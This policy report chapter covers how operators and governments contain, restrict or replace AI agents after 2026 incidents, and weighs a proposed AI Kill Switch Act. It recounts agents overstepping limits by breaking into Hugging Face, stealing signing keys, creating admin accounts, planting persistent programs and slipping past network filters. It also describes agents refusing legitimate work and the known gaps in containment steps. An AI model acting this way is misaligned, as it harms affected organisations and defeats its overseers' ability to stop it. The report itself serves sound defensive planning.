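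The Medicare case is fairly strong evidence against relying on goodwill alone. OpenAI had found the breach and had promised in July to be open about its models' behaviour, yet it waited four weeks. A deadline that allowed later corrections would have removed its stated reason for waiting. All three American states allow for incomplete information in this way, and the EU code does so through follow-up reports.

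Staff can also make it harder for a company to conceal problems. SB 53 protects employees who manage safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators are not protected, although they may be the first to see a problem. It also says the consequences of companies' own reports are unclear.

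Lawmakers could address deliberate ignorance more directly by requiring developers to search their test records regularly. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, and an auditor could check that the company had done the search and included all the transcripts. Anthropic's first review accidentally left out a set of them.

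## Containing and replacing AI systems

A company can report an incident while its agents are still running. Someone then has to stop them, quickly if they are damaging systems, and someone else may have to take over their work. Agents that refuse work have in effect stopped already, so the office that relied on them needs a substitute.

### Containment step by step

Responders often take several of these steps at once, but the order below is the usual one.

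| Step | Who can take it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the runs | The operator, or the developer or cloud company that hosts the agents | Programs the agents started on other machines |
| Revoke credentials | The service that accepts them | Keys that can produce new credentials |
| Isolate networks | The operator, cloud company or network operator, sometimes on a state's orders | Routes nobody knew about |
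| Remove what agents left behind | The owner of each system they used | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Restrict the model | The developer, and anyone else who holds the weights | Related versions and published weights |
| Restart in stages | Whoever ran the agents | Rare behaviour that a small trial does not reveal |

An organisation can do most of this alone if all its agents run on its own machines, but it needs outside help once they have reached other people's systems.

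Ending a run stops the agent but not the programs it has started elsewhere. During the July attack, agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI. If OpenAI had ended all the runs that evening, the program would probably have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it. Similarly, only the hosting company Modal or its customer could have switched off the cloud computer the agents had taken over.

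Revoking credentials also requires help from other organisations, since only Hugging Face could replace the ones stolen from it. OpenAI revoked its agents' own credentials on 5 July, but four days later the rebuilt software store was issuing agents passes valid for a year. The store used a signing key to mark passes as genuine, and the agents that recovered a stolen copy of the key on 19 July could make new administrator passes at any time. Cancelling individual passes achieves little when agents can make more, so the operator has to replace the key, which also locks out staff until they get new passes.

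Network isolation failed at OpenAI when it covered only the routes that staff knew about. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July with those routes blocked, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. On 20 July OpenAI denied all outbound traffic from these workloads, and later removed the store from that environment. A complete block doesn't depend on knowing every route, but it stops agents from doing legitimate work that needs a connection.

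The agents must also be unable to change the barrier. On 19 July, agents created new internet-facing entry points in OpenAI's cloud account, and the company is now building network boundaries that its workloads cannot change. Internet providers can block addresses from outside, but this is crude. The agents reached Hugging Face partly through public web services, and blocking those services would also have cut off the services' ordinary users.

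In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, ended six of the agents' programs and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Material on other people's systems is harder to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it needed GitHub to take down what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. Claude published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, and deleting it from the public registry could not remove it from them. Responders should copy whatever they can reach before deleting it, as OpenAI did with the files that helped link its agents to Hugging Face.

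Restricting the model took OpenAI longer than ending the runs. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main attacking model and of models derived from it, but four days later it found another version of the same family in use. It moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A developer that keeps a list of every version and where it runs could restrict a model much faster.

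A milder restriction is to change the instructions and software around the model. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's models attacked outside infrastructure less than 1 per cent as often when they ran with the set-up of the company's commercial coding product. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of 700 attackers, which might be too many, because one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others in July.

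Small trials are a weak test of whether it is safe to restart the agents. If one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, a trial with 1,000 agents has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). The operator therefore needs alarms that keep working at full scale, and somebody with the authority to stop the agents again. After the July attack, OpenAI began approving each kind of work separately and setting limits on networks and prompts for each. Even lower-risk cyber tests were not automatically allowed to resume.

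### The company pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work that had not directly caused an incident. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August it said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after both training pauses had ended.

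Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It does not appear to have published a date for resuming the cyber tests.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India links the pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press links it to agents' probing of American government websites during the summer.

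OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. As of early October, OpenAI did not appear to have announced an end to the September pause.

Representative Mike Lawler, a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, is sceptical of pauses in general. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), he says of states that have stopped the building of AI infrastructure, "A pause is not a safeguard." He argues that a pause neither creates a kill switch nor reveals which agents are already on a hospital's network, and that other countries will continue anyway.

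OpenAI's experience partly supports him, because an agent got past a filter just over three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. But restarting too early can be worse, as OpenAI's cyber tests showed in July. A pause is useful if engineers use it to find and fix the weakness, and if the company decides beforehand what evidence would justify a restart.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

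A developer can restrict a model only if it controls every copy. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and copy them and run the model offline. The website hosting the weights can delete them, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model, but neither step affects copies on people's own computers.

A leak of model weights can be irreversible. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

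Trade restrictions do not withdraw weights that have already been released either. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu AI. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face could still download Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and use it to investigate the July attack. A government could go further and ban the use of a model, but law-abiding organisations would comply first, and the people it most wanted to stop might ignore the ban. Repairing the weaknesses that the model can exploit is a better defence.

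### RAND's studies of emergency response

RAND, an American research organisation, published two studies in 2025 on possible responses to a loss of control over an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Elika Somani and colleagues, covers detection, escalation and containment. It finds that governments and developers have no shared definition of loss of control and no agreed thresholds for raising the alarm, and it recommends that they agree on both and plan their response in advance. OpenAI's handling of the message board in June supports the study's concern about escalation.

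Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* examines three extreme options for a far worse case, in which an AI system has spread to computers around the world and nobody can switch it off.

| Option | How it might work | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | A nuclear explosion far above the ground damages electronics over a wide area | It would also damage power grids and hospitals, many computers might survive, and other states could mistake it for an attack |
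| Global internet shutdown | Network operators cut the connections between copies of the system | Operators in nearly every country would have to cooperate, and payments and emergency communications would fail |
| Specialised AI programs | They hunt for the system and delete it, or multiply and use up the computing power it needs | Nobody has shown that they would work, and they could get out of control themselves |

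Vermeer concludes that existing tools may be ineffective and that using them carries serious risks of collateral harm. A government would also need to be almost certain that the threat was real before using any of them, because doing so could kill people even if the alarm was false. The study therefore strengthens the case for acting early, while an operator can still end the runs and a mistaken shutdown would lose only a few hours of work.

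The persistent botnet that Amodei fears would fall between the July attack and Vermeer's case. No single company could end it, but cloud companies, device makers and network operators might contain it together if they had agreed beforehand on what each would do.

### How stopping one model stops other services

The American government's order to Anthropic in 2026 shows how broad an order to suspend access to an AI model can be. Anthropic received it at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

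CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. However, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Any software that sent requests to those models lost access too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that companies might not know where they used the models. Some software switches automatically to the newest model, and some reaches it through another company's platform. For example, a benefits office with no Anthropic contract might have a translation supplier that uses Fable 5. The office would notice only that its letters were no longer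 being translated.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. It had allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 a few days earlier, and Anthropic began restoring wider access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so many customers could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An order covering all of the company's models would have been much harder for customers to cope with. Before stopping a model, a government should ask the supplier which public services use it, directly or through other companies. The supplier will not always know, so agencies need their own lists.

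### Replacing a system that refuses

Suppose the AI agents that pay a ministry's bills suddenly refuse to pay 400 invoices. The ministry needs to get the legitimate ones paid while investigators examine the refusals. Switching the agents off would gain nothing and would make the cause harder to find.

A person should check a sample of the refused work to see whether the agents were right before the rest goes to a substitute. If the agents refused to pay suppliers whose bank details all changed overnight, for example, they may have caught a fraud, and a more compliant model would send the money to the thieves.

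The ministry can then try the quickest remedies first. A fresh copy of the model without the agents' shared notes takes minutes to start, and it will work if a stored instruction caused the refusals. If the refusals began with an update, the previous version may still accept the work, if the supplier still offers it. The ministry will need an exemption or a different service if the supplier's filter is blocking the work, and a different model if the current one learned in training to decline this kind of work.

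A government with many AI suppliers can still lack replacements for a system it has to shut down. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* names eight companies that made AI agreements with the Pentagon in 2026: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. Some of them are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models, so there may be fewer than eight independent alternatives. Models with similar safety rules may also refuse the same task, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

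Switching to another model also takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check beforehand whether data rules, promises to customers or testing requirements call for a review. An agency that waits to check until its first model stops working could spend days on paperwork. It could instead send one case in twenty to its second supplier every day, to discover any broken connection or unexpected refusal before it needs the backup.

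Models with published weights have an advantage here because the supplier cannot withdraw them. An agency can keep a tested copy on its own machines for years. The agency has to pay for those machines, and the model will gradually fall behind newer ones, but it may be good enough for a few weeks of urgent work.

Manual procedures depend on having enough trained people. Suppose AI agents process 6,000 pension claims a day, and 60 staff can each process 25 by hand. Without the agents, the staff can process only 1,500 claims a day, so 22,500 are waiting after five working days. If the agents then return and can handle 7,200 a day, and the staff keep helping, the office clears 2,700 old claims a day and needs more than eight working days to catch up. The office should decide in advance whose claims come first, such as those of people with no other income.

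An older computer system can reduce the backlog if somebody has maintained it. Many such systems follow fixed rules, so they will not refuse work unexpectedly, but those rules may not reflect recent changes in the law. Agencies often save money by switching the old system off when its replacement arrives. For essential payments, agencies would be safer keeping the old system usable until they have practised working without the AI model.

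### Legal powers to halt, exclude or compel

Governments already have several relevant powers, most of which they acquired for other purposes.

| Power | What it allows | Use on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No known use |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 58 | A national regulator can limit or ban the processing of personal data | Used: Italy's regulator halted ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023 |
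| US emergency directives, 44 U.S.C. § 3553(h) | The Homeland Security secretary can order civilian federal agencies to protect or disconnect their systems | No known use on an AI model |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreign nationals get a technology | Used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| US supply-chain exclusion, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and FASCSA | Agencies can exclude a supplier they consider a risk | Used on Anthropic in 2026, with opposite results in two courts |
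| US Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4511 | The president can make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026, but untested for compelling access to a model |
| US sanctions law (IEEPA), 50 U.S.C. § 1702 | The president can block dealings that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency | Used on a Russian group that made disinformation with AI, but not known to have stopped a model |
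| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down a model | Bill only |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | A federal institute would write standards for finding agents and revoking their access | Bill only |

The European Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably could not have used Article 93 on the unreleased model that led the July attack. It might have been able to use it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

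On 13 December 2020, after hackers had tampered with updates to SolarWinds' network software, American officials issued an emergency directive ordering civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day. A similar directive could make those agencies disconnect an AI agent, but it would not bind the supplier, private customers or the military.

Sanctions are poorly suited to the incidents of 2026 because the law allows them only in response to a threat from abroad. The government could sanction a foreign company that let its AI agents attack American systems, but not an American company whose test had gone wrong.

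In a mass refusal, a government needs powers to obtain a service rather than to stop one. If thousands of customers moved to the same second supplier on the same day, that supplier could run short of computing capacity. The Defense Production Act might give priority to work related to national defence. It is much less clear that the president could use the Act to make a company change how its model behaves. Even a valid order would not change the model by itself, so the company would have to retrain it, remove a filter or supply a different model.

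The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations control the agents on their own networks. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Josh Gottheimer, explains that the bill's standards would cover keeping a continuous inventory of agents, checking who built them and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The office describes no power for the government to order a shutdown. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy, which could sell products to meet such standards, but the inventory is still needed because an agency cannot disconnect agents it does not know it has.

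The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a planned bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would go much further than the other powers, which deal mainly with existing systems, because it would limit what companies build.

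### How the Kill Switch bill would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so its sponsors had drafted that text before the public knew about OpenAI's part in the attack, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the attack the trigger for the bill.

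The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the technology and offers it to others. Such companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the model down. They would not have to give the government its own switch. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order and that officials would have no direct access to its servers.

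The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitors
- "loss of control", which means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

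A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The bill might not have applied to the best-known incidents of 2026, because its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face, the UK institute's case and the Medicare breach all began in tests. A government lawyer could argue that an agent has left the test once it enters someone else's system, but the bill's wording does not settle this. The model behind most of the July attack might also fall outside the bill because OpenAI did not offer it to customers.

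The bill might cover mass refusal, perhaps unintentionally. Its examples of loss of control include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its operator in a context relating to critical infrastructure. If a power company's agents declined to restart a substation, officials could argue that this was a covered incident. Shutting the agents down would not restore the electricity, but the bill also asks officials to consider requiring companies to be able to move work to a backup or an earlier version, which may be its most useful provision for handling refusals.

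### Weighing a standing power to shut models down

Supporters argue that the government needs clear authority before an emergency. In a BBC interview quoted by MyJoyOnline, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Lieu complained that officials had to invoke an export law "awkwardly" in June. A law written for this purpose could have let them ask for a narrower restriction, such as disabling the ability that worried them, before the 18 days of disruption. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

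A government order would rarely stop a company's agents sooner than a company that wanted to stop them itself, because a secretary would first have to learn of the incident and consult two other officials. The power to give such an order would matter more if the company disputed the danger or feared losing business. No developer is known to have refused a government's request to stop harmful agents in 2026.

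The Next Web points out the risk of political misuse, since the administration of the day would decide when to give the order. This risk is more than theoretical, because a federal judge found in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that the government had punished the company for its speech. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough that an official who disliked a company might be able to claim an incident had occurred. Audits, a report to Congress and court review would make misuse easier to expose, but only after the company had shut the model down.

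Honest mistakes may be the more common danger. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary who would hold this power, found the AI theory of the November outages plausible. The bill would have required him to consult the Director of National Intelligence, who thought the outages had separate technical causes, but not to agree with the Director.

A shutdown mechanism also creates a risk, because an attacker who took control of it or forged a convincing order could stop every service that relied on the model. Requiring two people at the company to confirm each order with the government through a separate channel would make this harder and delay a real shutdown by only a few minutes.

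The case for requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown is stronger. A working shutdown would help a company stop its own agents even if the government never ordered it to, and the incidents of 2026 showed that companies could take days to find every copy of a model. Regulators could test the shutdown with regular drills, in which the company stops one model and its customers switch to their backups. The drills would also reveal which public services have no backup.

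The emergency power is easier to defend if it is narrow and temporary. The bill requires the secretary to act in proportion to the incident, but it sets no expiry date for orders. Congress could make each order lapse after three days unless a court extended it. Officials could then stop a dangerous model just as quickly, but they would have to show a judge their evidence to keep it off for as long as Fable 5 was off in June.
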